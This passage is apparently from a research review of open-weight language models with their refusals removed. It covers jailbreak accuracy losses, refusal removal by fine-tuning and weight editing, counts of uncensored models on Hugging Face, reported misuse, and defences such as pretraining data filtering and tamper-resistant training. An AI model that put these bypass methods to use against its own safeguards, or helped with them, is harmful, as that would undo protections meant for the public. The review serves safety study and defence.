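### Compliance, accuracy and uplift

Compliance is the share of requests that a model answers instead of refusing, and accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out a task, so it also depends on the person and what other help they have.

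Suppose an unaligned model complies with 95 of 100 requests and would answer 30 of them correctly if it never refused. The user gets at most 30 correct answers, and only 25 if all five refusals fall on questions the model would have got right. If the refusals are unrelated to which questions the model can answer, the expected number is 28.5 (95% of 30). The user also gets at least 65 wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the right ones. If a web search would have found 24 of the 30 correct answers, the model adds six.

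A model can be willing to answer but do it badly, or refuse a request it could answer well. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test in which refusal behaviour was a poor guide to the functional risk of the protein sequences that models wrote.

Uplift is the hardest of these to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that biology benchmarks do not test whether a novice can get expert-level answers out of a model, or apply them during a long, complicated task. To find out, researchers have to give the model to some people and not others, and compare how they do. No one appears to have published such a trial with a small unaligned model, so the evidence here is mostly about accuracy.

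### The jailbreak tax

Answers to dangerous requests are hard to check for accuracy because the grader needs expertise. This is why Kaunismaa and colleagues checked their automated scores against human experts. And if a jailbroken model gives bad instructions, the jailbreak may have made the answer worse, or the model may never have been able to give a better one.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to discuss biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to decline those subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training. Odd wording alone might make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept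 only the problems the model could solve in that form.

The team then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals and compared each model's accuracy with what it had been before the refusals were there:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the bypass counts only the questions the model answered, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the bypass works. For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. A tax of 91%, the highest on that test, means it solved only about 8% of those it attempted after the bypass.

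Across all the tests, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Methods in which another model repeatedly rewrote the request generally reduced accuracy the most, even though the team had told that model not to change the question. Fine-tuning the refusals away and filling the prompt with examples of compliance both reduced accuracy very little. A method's success rate did not predict its tax. On Claude, two methods got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

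Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by about the same amount in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But in a follow-up from Anthropic, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models lost less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, and the weakest model lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on biology tests, while the strongest lost 7.7%. The choice of jailbreaks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 disguised the request in some kind of code, and the weaker models often answered wrongly because they couldn't decode the question.

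Zhu and colleagues also found a larger loss on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that needed the least (12.0%). In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, the average loss was 40%. But the strongest model lost just 2% under the best attack, and the team advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

Someone running an unaligned model at home largely avoids this tax, because there are no refusals to get around and the user can ask in plain words. Altering the weights may still make the model's answers worse. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning did little damage, but it only had to undo refusals that the team had recently added. Undoing a developer's full safety training may do more.

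### Six unaligned models

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, by John Halloran of the US contractor Leidos, examines what models lose when their weights are changed directly. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and three counterparts of the same sizes that reason step by step before answering. Halloran modified each model in two ways, by fine-tuning it on data that included some harmful examples and by editing its weights directly to suppress refusal.

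The table shows the average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests, with the average fall relative to each original model in brackets.

| Version | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 55.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 33.4% (down 62.3%) | 28.4% (down 45.3%) |
| After direct editing | 23.7% (down 74.4%) | 41.1% (down 29.3%) |

The relative falls in refusal rates make the reasoning models look more resistant than they were. They refused much less often than the instruction-tuned models to begin with, and still refused less often after fine-tuning. After direct editing they refused more often than the instruction-tuned models, but largely because one 4-billion-parameter model still declined 70.6% of the requests.

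Neither fine-tuning nor direct editing was clearly better at removing refusals, and each produced the more compliant version of three models. But fine-tuning harmed accuracy more. Halloran tested the models on questions that invite common misconceptions and on summarizing city council meetings. Fine-tuning raised the error rate by 8.9 percentage points on the questions and 41.2 on the summaries. After fine-tuning, 96.7% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's summaries contained factual errors, up from 54.7%. Direct editing raised the error rate by 3.6 points on the questions and slightly reduced it on the summaries.

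General ability followed the same pattern. Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 13.4% and direct editing by 2.2%.

Halloran also tested whether the unaligned models were better at doing harm. In one test, each model tried to talk another model into breaking its rules. Direct editing raised the success rate in all 12 comparisons, but fine-tuning lowered it in six. A refusal rate can be misleading because a model that refuses less often may also be worse at the task. Fine-tuning the reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama cut its refusals from 45.4% to 21.7%, but its success rate against one target also fell, from 64.6% to 35.2%.

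The other test used 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. Direct editing raised every model's score, while fine-tuning lowered the scores of three of the six. These results are harder to interpret because GPT-4o judged whether each reply would help, and some models' scores had little room to rise. Before any alteration, GPT-4o counted 98.1% of the instruction-tuned Llama's replies as helpful, although the same model refused 98.4% of the requests in the standard set. A model's refusal rate evidently depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses.

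Fine-tuning may have done poorly partly because of how this study did it. The harmful versions that *TamperBench* selected had kept most of their general ability, so it would be wrong to assume that unaligned models are usually damaged. Some are, and a user can't tell from a low refusal rate whether theirs is.

### The safety gap and model size

If removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge mostly intact, the result should be more dangerous when the model knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested this at FAR.AI with Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. They multiplied two rates to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

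capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the unaligned version of a model and the original. Compliance is measured on open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to dangerous work. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a tendency to refuse could not hide its knowledge.

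These are the results for biology when the researchers removed refusals by direct editing. The gap is calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Accuracy, unaligned | Compliance, original and unaligned | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 56% | 2%, 67% | 0.36 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% | 3%, 85% | 0.54 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 74% | 0%, 98% | 0.73 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 18%, 99% | 0.66 |
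| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 65% | 75%, 92% | 0.10 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74% | 43%, 99% | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% | 20%, 100% | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% | 21%, 98% | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points in these models. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding that refusing and producing harmful content depend on different weights.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow, which is broadly true, though the reasons vary. Qwen's gap grew from 0.41 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 32 billion. About two-thirds of that increase came from the original model refusing more often, and the unaligned version became only a little more capable. For someone who already has the unaligned version, only its capability matters, not the size of the gap. By this measure, the unaligned 8-billion-parameter Llama scores 0.73,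 and one nearly nine times its size scores 0.81.

Small models look better on this measure than they should, because a model that knew nothing and never refused would still score 0.25 by guessing among four options. If the Llama models guessed blindly whenever they didn't know, the 1-billion-parameter version knew about 41% of the answers, the 8-billion version 65% and the 70-billion version 76%, which is a wider gap than in the raw scores.

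Multiplying the rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure overstates the danger if the model is less accurate on dangerous requests. Lower accuracy seems likely, since working instructions contain more obscure details than a multiple-choice question.

### What small models know

Those models date from 2024. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for a somewhat newer model with 32 billion parameters, small enough to run at home. Meta compared it with three much larger open-weight models from 2025. The last three tests in the table cover practical laboratory knowledge.

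| Test | Meta's 32B model | Larger open models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 78.1% | 83.2% to 86.4% | Not given |
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6% | 65.9% to 76.5% | Not given |
| WMDP, cyber | 63.6% | 61.4% to 70.5% | Not given |
| Virology | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Human pathogens | 31.2% | 33.2% to 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 38.5% to 47.4% | 33.0% |

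The same model scores 78% on the biology questions in WMDP and 24% on a laboratory test. Each WMDP question has four options and one correct answer. Questions in the laboratory tests list several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones, so guessing is almost useless. They are also closer to what a person would need to know when an experiment goes wrong. The laboratory scores are probably the better guide to whether a local model could fill a gap in a procedure.

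A 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download scores about as well as human experts, at least on these tests, and the experts who took the pathogen and molecular biology tests were answering questions in their own fields. But the model still gets two-thirds or more of the questions wrong. Meta built it for programming, so other models of its size may know more biology.

Results were similar on cyber tasks that a program can check. The model solved 10 of 40 professional-level security puzzles in at least one of ten attempts, about as many as the larger models. Neither it nor the larger models fully broke into any of ten practice machines.

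Large open-weight models have since scored much higher. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models, most of them far too big for a home computer. On the human pathogens test, all 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' 31%. On an updated set of virology questions, the best model scored 56.4% and the experts 21.1%. On the molecular biology test, the 13 models scored between 43.2% and 59.3%, compared with 32.7% for Meta's small model.

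More recent scores for small models are scarcer. *BioStudyBench* (October 2026) tests models on the results of biomedical studies that came out after their training. It covers ordinary medicine, not hazardous topics, but it includes Qwen3.8 27B, a current model that would run at home.

| Model | Without the data | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% |
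| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% |

Without the data, the small model did almost as well as GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model tested, but it fell well behind when it had to carry out an analysis. With only 25 tasks, small differences mean little, but a gap of 25 points is probably real.

### Confident errors or a temporary gap

One reading of this evidence is that small models' errors protect the public. An unaligned model given a safe completion would produce a fluent procedure with several wrong details, and a user without the expertise to write the procedure couldn't correct it either. If a procedure has five missing details and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right about once in 400 attempts.

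On the other reading, this protection will soon disappear. If accuracy on each detail rises to 80%, all five will be right about one time in three. A fairly ordinary benchmark improvement could therefore turn a useless assistant into a dangerous one, even if no single model looks like a breakthrough.

Which reading is closer to the truth depends partly on whether small models are gaining factual knowledge or only getting better at reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured factual knowledge in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After adjusting for model size, accuracy showed no statistically significant change over time (0.13 percentage points a month). It would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year if factual knowledge had kept pace with the general improvement in capability per parameter. Reasoning did improve, with ability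 per parameter doubling roughly every three and a half months.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that knowledge rose more reliably with model size than reasoning did, and that some models with 3 or 4 billion parameters already reasoned competitively. A small model may be limited in how many facts it can hold. If so, better training would not help much with obscure ones.

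There is some evidence against a fixed limit. On the test in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a tenfold increase in model size added 7.6 points in the Qwen3 family and 14.8 in its successor, Qwen3.5. This suggests that better training data can fit more knowledge into the same number of parameters, although changes in post-training may be part of the reason. But the larger gain from size does not show that the smallest Qwen3.5 models know more than their predecessors. The study of 100 models is more direct evidence, and it favours the view that rare facts will remain a weakness of small models for some time.

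That weakness matters less if the facts are available elsewhere. Meta gave its models questions that normally require a particular scientific paper, first with no help and then with a tool that searched a collection including those papers. The tool raised accuracy greatly, and the 32-billion-parameter model did about as well as one with 480 billion. A local model that reasons well and can search the web does not need to have every fact stored, but it still can't supply facts that are both rare in its training data and hard to look up.

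The value of an answer also depends on how easily the user can discover its mistakes. A faulty program usually fails when someone runs it, and the user can paste the error message back into the model and try again. A faulty laboratory procedure may take weeks to fail and give no clear sign of which step was wrong. Confident errors therefore protect much less against hacking than against biological weapons, and faster progress in reasoning will probably erode the protection against hacking first.

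## What is seen of modified models in circulation

Three research teams have surveyed Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, to learn how many people have unaligned models and what they do with them, which laboratory tests can't measure. Their counts are good evidence that unaligned models are plentiful and easy to get. They are much weaker evidence of how people use the models, because what someone types into a model on their own computer normally stays there.

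### Counting unaligned models

Hugging Face had over 2 million models in September 2025, too many to download and test. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, therefore searched the models' names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "roleplay". The search found 8,608 repositories (pages where people publish a model's files), about 0.4% of the site, from 1,303 accounts.

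A keyword search misses any model whose publisher chose different words. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find such models by mapping how models descend from one another. A model's page often names its parent model and its training data. If the parent rarely refuses, or the data contain harmful answers, the new model probably rarely refuses either. The team gathered 17,104 candidates, labelled 2,436 as examples, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest from their descriptions and their links to other models. It classified 11,598 as unaligned, though some of these had never had any safety training to remove.

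On the labelled examples, the program was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. But the labels came largely from what publishers had written about their models. About nine in ten of the candidates came from a search for words like "uncensored", so a model with an innocuous name could have been missed. Lin and colleagues tested 84 models from their list with 55 harmful requests each and judged all 84 to be uncensored, although on average the models still refused nearly a third of the requests.

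10a Labs, an AI security company, published the most recent count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It searched in English, Chinese and Japanese and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as false matches, but no person checked its decisions. If so many of these results were false, Sokhansanj's count probably also includes a fair number of ordinary models, since words like "roleplay" and "freed" can describe those too.

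| Survey | Latest data | How the team identified models | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Search terms, then descriptions and family ties | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords and known publishers, sorted by GPT-5 | 12,360 |

The three lists must overlap heavily, so adding their totals would double-count many entries. The last figure also includes 178 collections of harmful training data. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a smaller figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, presumably because it covers only models with one of three tags.

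### A few producers and many copies

Lin and colleagues found 42 new unaligned models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj saw growth slow in 2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models for people to alter. The slowdown did not last. Removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally until November 2025, when a free tool made it possible with a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly altered models a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. More than half of the later models were made with the new tool.

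Most of the repositories contain compressed copies. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original unaligned models and 8,164 compressed versions, an average of about 2.4 per original. The people who alter models are mostly different from those who compress them. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of those accounts had published only one, whereas three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs deliberately collected everything from prolific publishers, so it may have somewhat overstated this concentration.

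10a Labs argues that this copying keeps unaligned models available, because deleting an original does not delete the copies on other accounts and websites. One of the three big accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says the models survive elsewhere but does not say how many it found.

Downloads are concentrated too. Sokhansanj found that models from five accounts made up 60.6% of downloads, and models from 20 accounts made up 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but the results show that it is for five accounts.) The same account ranked first in both studies, with 21.5% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data and 36% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data.

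The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, with smaller peaks at 3 billion and 13 billion. 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The typical unaligned model in circulation is therefore easy to run at home but probably not very good at filling the gaps in a technical answer, because such small models know few obscure facts.

It is less clear how many people prefer compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that these made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that people mostly want the full-precision versions. The 10.1% looks too low, because the account with 21.5% of all downloads mainly publishes compressed copies, and Sokhansanj's method counted a repository as uncompressed unless it was labeled as compressed.

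Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models on 50 requests that they were supposed to refuse. On average, they complied fully or partly with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. An earlier preprint, which other researchers still cite, gave 74.1% and 18.8%. Model size made no consistent difference, but all 20 had roughly 14 billion parameters or more, so the test did not include the most common size. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the test measured only willingness.

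### Downloads and users

The repositories in Sokhansanj's survey together had 43.1 million downloads, not counting the 9.7% with no download figure. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

Nobody knows how many people the 43.1 million downloads represent. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time. There could also be more users than downloads, since one copy can serve a whole website or be passed from person to person on a memory stick.

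Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each model on their list, which implies a total of about 179 million. But seven of the ten most downloaded models, with about 73 million downloads together, were original releases from the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. The most downloaded, with nearly 20 million, was a base model that Mistral released without moderation. Many people download base models to build something else, so these figures are a poor measure of demand for unaligned models.

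The developer of the single-command tool claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total, according to *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*. These are the developer's own figures, but they at least refer to models that someone deliberately altered.

### What people build with them

Publishers often describe what their models are for. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for keywords and found the following uses, with some models counted more than once.

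| Advertised use | Models |
|---|---|
| Uncensored answers in general | 5,056 |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |

Sex and fiction are evidently much more popular than hacking. Lin and colleagues call all of these "malicious functionalities", though the term describes anatomy and most fiction poorly.

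Finished applications are better evidence of use than descriptions. Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI websites and found 52 services that ran on unaligned models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 helped with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, at least 183 of whom had mentioned paying for it. Some of its users had reportedly created role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The paper's abstract refers to hundreds of malicious applications, but its results list 57, including 14 from GitHub, a website for sharing software.

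The two studies of GitHub reached quite different conclusions. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications using unaligned models and considered most of them benign. The 14 malicious ones were all for adult role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitated Hitler. 10a Labs found 1,643 and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on having no safeguards. It classified the other 75% as ambiguous and none as benign, even though 16% of the total were tools for processing documents.

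10a Labs' list includes 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators. Security professionals test their own systems with many of the techniques criminals use, so it is hard to tell from a program's description who will run it. Most of the applications on the list probably have few users. Together they had about 11,600 GitHub stars, or around seven each. A star is roughly equivalent to a bookmark.

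New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase began several months before the single-command tool appeared, when installing a local model was becoming much easier. 10a Labs concludes that convenience matters more to developers than the number of models available. This seems right, since a developer needs only one model that works.

There is also some direct evidence of criminal interest. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned an unaligned model from their list. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one at home or recommended models for it. The researchers searched by model name, so they would have missed any seller who kept the name secret.

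### Reported misuse

News reports describe a few individual cases. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by NPR's Huo Jingnan, describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research how much explosive would destroy a building. A user on a cybercrime forum who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for the single-command tool. Several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models.

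These are mostly people's own claims, and none shows that the model gave a correct answer or that anyone acted on the answer. Huo also notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. So even if an attacker were confirmed to have used an unaligned model, they might not have needed one.

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models by NCITE, a counterterrorism research group supported by the Department of Homeland Security. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark in which altered open-weight models had almost no safeguards left. Such demonstrations and benchmarks can show that a model will discuss a weapon, but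 not that its instructions would work.

NCITE's Samuel Hunter is more concerned about encouragement than information. Some altered models responded to bomb plans with cheerful enthusiasm, and Hunter fears the effect on a person who has nobody else to talk to. This danger does not depend on accuracy, so a small model that is unreliable on facts could be as harmful as a large one. It also has little to do with safe answers from commercial models, because the user isn't trying to recover information those answers leave out.

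The person using a local model is not always its owner. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that criminals can take over computers running open models and use them to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation.

### Reasons for wanting fewer refusals

Many people have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. Security researchers need to write attack code to test defences. In an NPR story carried by WYSU, Hunter suggested that police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack. Anyone building a filter for harmful text needs examples of it, which an ordinary model often refuses to write. Lin and colleagues compiled a public safety benchmark from the answers of unaligned models they tested, and Kaunismaa and colleagues needed unaligned models for their experiments on chemical weapons.

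Fiction accounts for much of the demand. A novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer, and adults may want erotic stories, which are legal in many countries. The surveys cannot separate these uses from abusive ones because they rely mostly on tags and descriptions. The child abuse prompts on the role-play service show that both kinds of use can occur on the same website and with the same model.

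People also modify models for political reasons. Sokhansanj's 50 "unsafe" requests include some that break only Chinese rules, such as requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence and a social media post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. A model that answers these counts as less safe in the results, although most people outside China would see nothing wrong with either request. Removing refusals may be the simplest way to discuss such subjects with a local model from a Chinese developer.

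Models also mistakenly refuse harmless questions, particularly ones that resemble dangerous requests. How often this happens may depend on how users access the model. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chatbots' web interfaces consistently apply more restrictive moderation, but this finding is about strictness in general and does not establish how many of the extra restrictions were mistakes.

Privacy and cost are reasons to run any local model, aligned or not. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists both, along with greater control, as reasons organizations adopt open-weight models. A doctor or lawyer with confidential files might choose a local model for privacy and then find that it refuses to summarize an account of a violent crime.

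The tool's developer told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, and argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This is a serious argument about opinions, art and politics, where no company has an obvious right to decide what is acceptable for everyone. It is much less persuasive about instructions for a biological weapon, which would endanger people who had no say in whether to release them. But the usual methods of removing refusals do not distinguish between the two, so someone who only wants to discuss Tibet may end up with a model that will also try to help with a weapon.

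Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce demand for unaligned models by letting communities or individuals adjust a model's values. That might satisfy many novelists and political users, but it would not reduce demand from people who want the dangerous material itself.

### From a safe answer to a local model

None of these surveys or news reports describes anyone giving a commercial model's safe answer to a local model and asking for the missing part. The closest example reverses the order. Sokhansanj cites a research team that had an unaligned model write basic malware, which a safeguarded model would have refused to write, and then used a more capable, safeguarded model to improve it. A local model completing a safe answer would have to supply the missing part without further help from the stronger model.

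Of the 52 services offering modified models that Lin and colleagues identified, 71% also offered ordinary or closed models, such as GPT-4o. The two kinds appear as options for the user, not as stages in a single process.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the procedure would leave almost no trace. The commercial provider would see only a request and its own safe answer, which would look like any other declined or partly answered question. The rest would happen on a private computer. A researcher would probably learn of it only if the user talked about it or the police examined the computer.

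The known cases suggest that people first try asking an unaligned model directly. The person in the pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an uncensored AI the question, and the instructions on underground forums were for building chatbots that would answer malicious requests directly. Someone who already has an unaligned model has little reason to use a commercial one unless the local model's answer is inadequate and the user can tell.

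## Tests of defences that are meant to last

Someone who already has an unaligned model will usually ask it the question directly, so a lasting defence has to address the information available from that model as well as from the commercial one. Researchers have tried keeping dangerous facts out of open-weight models, training models so that their refusals are harder to remove, and restoring refusals after someone has removed them. None of these defences has yet stopped a determined person who has the weights, but some take far more effort to undo than others.

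### Keeping facts out of the model

In pretraining data filtering, a developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns the facts in them. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, and other large developers report doing it too, but they publish few details. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran a much more open test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team came mostly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

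The team first searched every document for terms from a list related to dangerous biology. They then used a small classifier to check whether documents with at least two of the terms were about the dangerous subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training data.

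O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on the biology questions in WMDP. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on that test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

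Filtering also withstood tampering far better than safety training does. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subject, whereas earlier defences typically failed within a few hundred updates. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the defence that the team used for comparison, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

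Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but it doesn't stop the model from using that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and asked the models each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. A filtered local model could therefore still use a detail that a safe answer had accidentally included or that a web search had found. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject, stopped the models from using the passages until the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

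O'Brien and colleagues point out that this matters less if anyone with the search tool could read the passage without the model's help. A model that knows no biology may also search badly, as human novices do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody appears to have tested this in large models, and that no tamper-resistant defence against adding search tools exists yet.

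Filtering training data works better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers have removed toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. If so, filtering could keep a local model from completing a technical procedure but would do little to stop a value editor from adding a slant.

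### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering whole documents is crude, because a mostly harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

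With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because a defence that weakened as models grew would soon be useless.

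When Rathi and Radford asked the filtered models open-ended medical questions, they often got fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A user who asked such a model to fill the gaps in a safe answer would get the same kind of confident error. Filtering also made refusal training more effective. After the same training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

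In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents to train the model away from predicting medical text, making one such update after every 50 ordinary training updates. They then fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model trained without any filtering. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

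| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

(Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge.)

Suppression multiplied the text an attacker needs to undo the defence by about 20, compared with only 3 in the smallest models tested. The models lost little general ability, although they also got somewhat worse at biology. The protection is still weak in absolute terms. An attacker needs about one novel's worth of text to undo filtering and about 20 novels' worth, or 0.01% of the pretraining text, to undo suppression.

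These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the stock phrases of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to pass a test. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer trials, the suppressed models caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, but well after that they were still worse at medical questions than the filtered models.

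### The price of undoing it

Even 305 million tokens is cheap to process. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing time.

Their own experiments used protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins but hardly affected their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle in much larger models.

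Some biological models may not need retraining to recover capabilities that data filtering was meant to remove. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. A simple classifier using the model's internal state could still predict how harmful a virus was about as well as it could with an unfiltered model. It isn't clear that chatbots retain traces of filtered facts similarly.

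All these prices exclude the cost of obtaining suitable text. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but good hazardous instructions are much harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP questions and documents, a harmless stand-in, cost over $200,000, and they expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. Someone who assembled a hazardous collection would already have most of the facts, so the model would mainly help with finding and explaining them.

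Filtering is therefore most useful against an individual who downloads a model and relies on the information it already contains. It is weaker against an organized group, which could restore the missing information once and publish the result. It also does nothing about unfiltered models that people have already downloaded. Users will not voluntarily switch to a model that lacks this information, so filtering will take effect only as older models become so outdated that people no longer want them.

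### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering requires training a model from scratch. Tamper-resistant training starts with a finished model and tries to make its safeguards hard to remove. The best-known early method, called TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer simulates an attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Training tries to minimize the sum

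L = harm after the attack + λ × ability lost

where λ determines how much ability matters. Suppose one version of a model scores 0.1 for harm before the attack and 0.9 after it, while another scores 0.2 before and 0.4 after. If both are equally capable, TAR favours the second, because it counts only the harm that remains possible after tampering.

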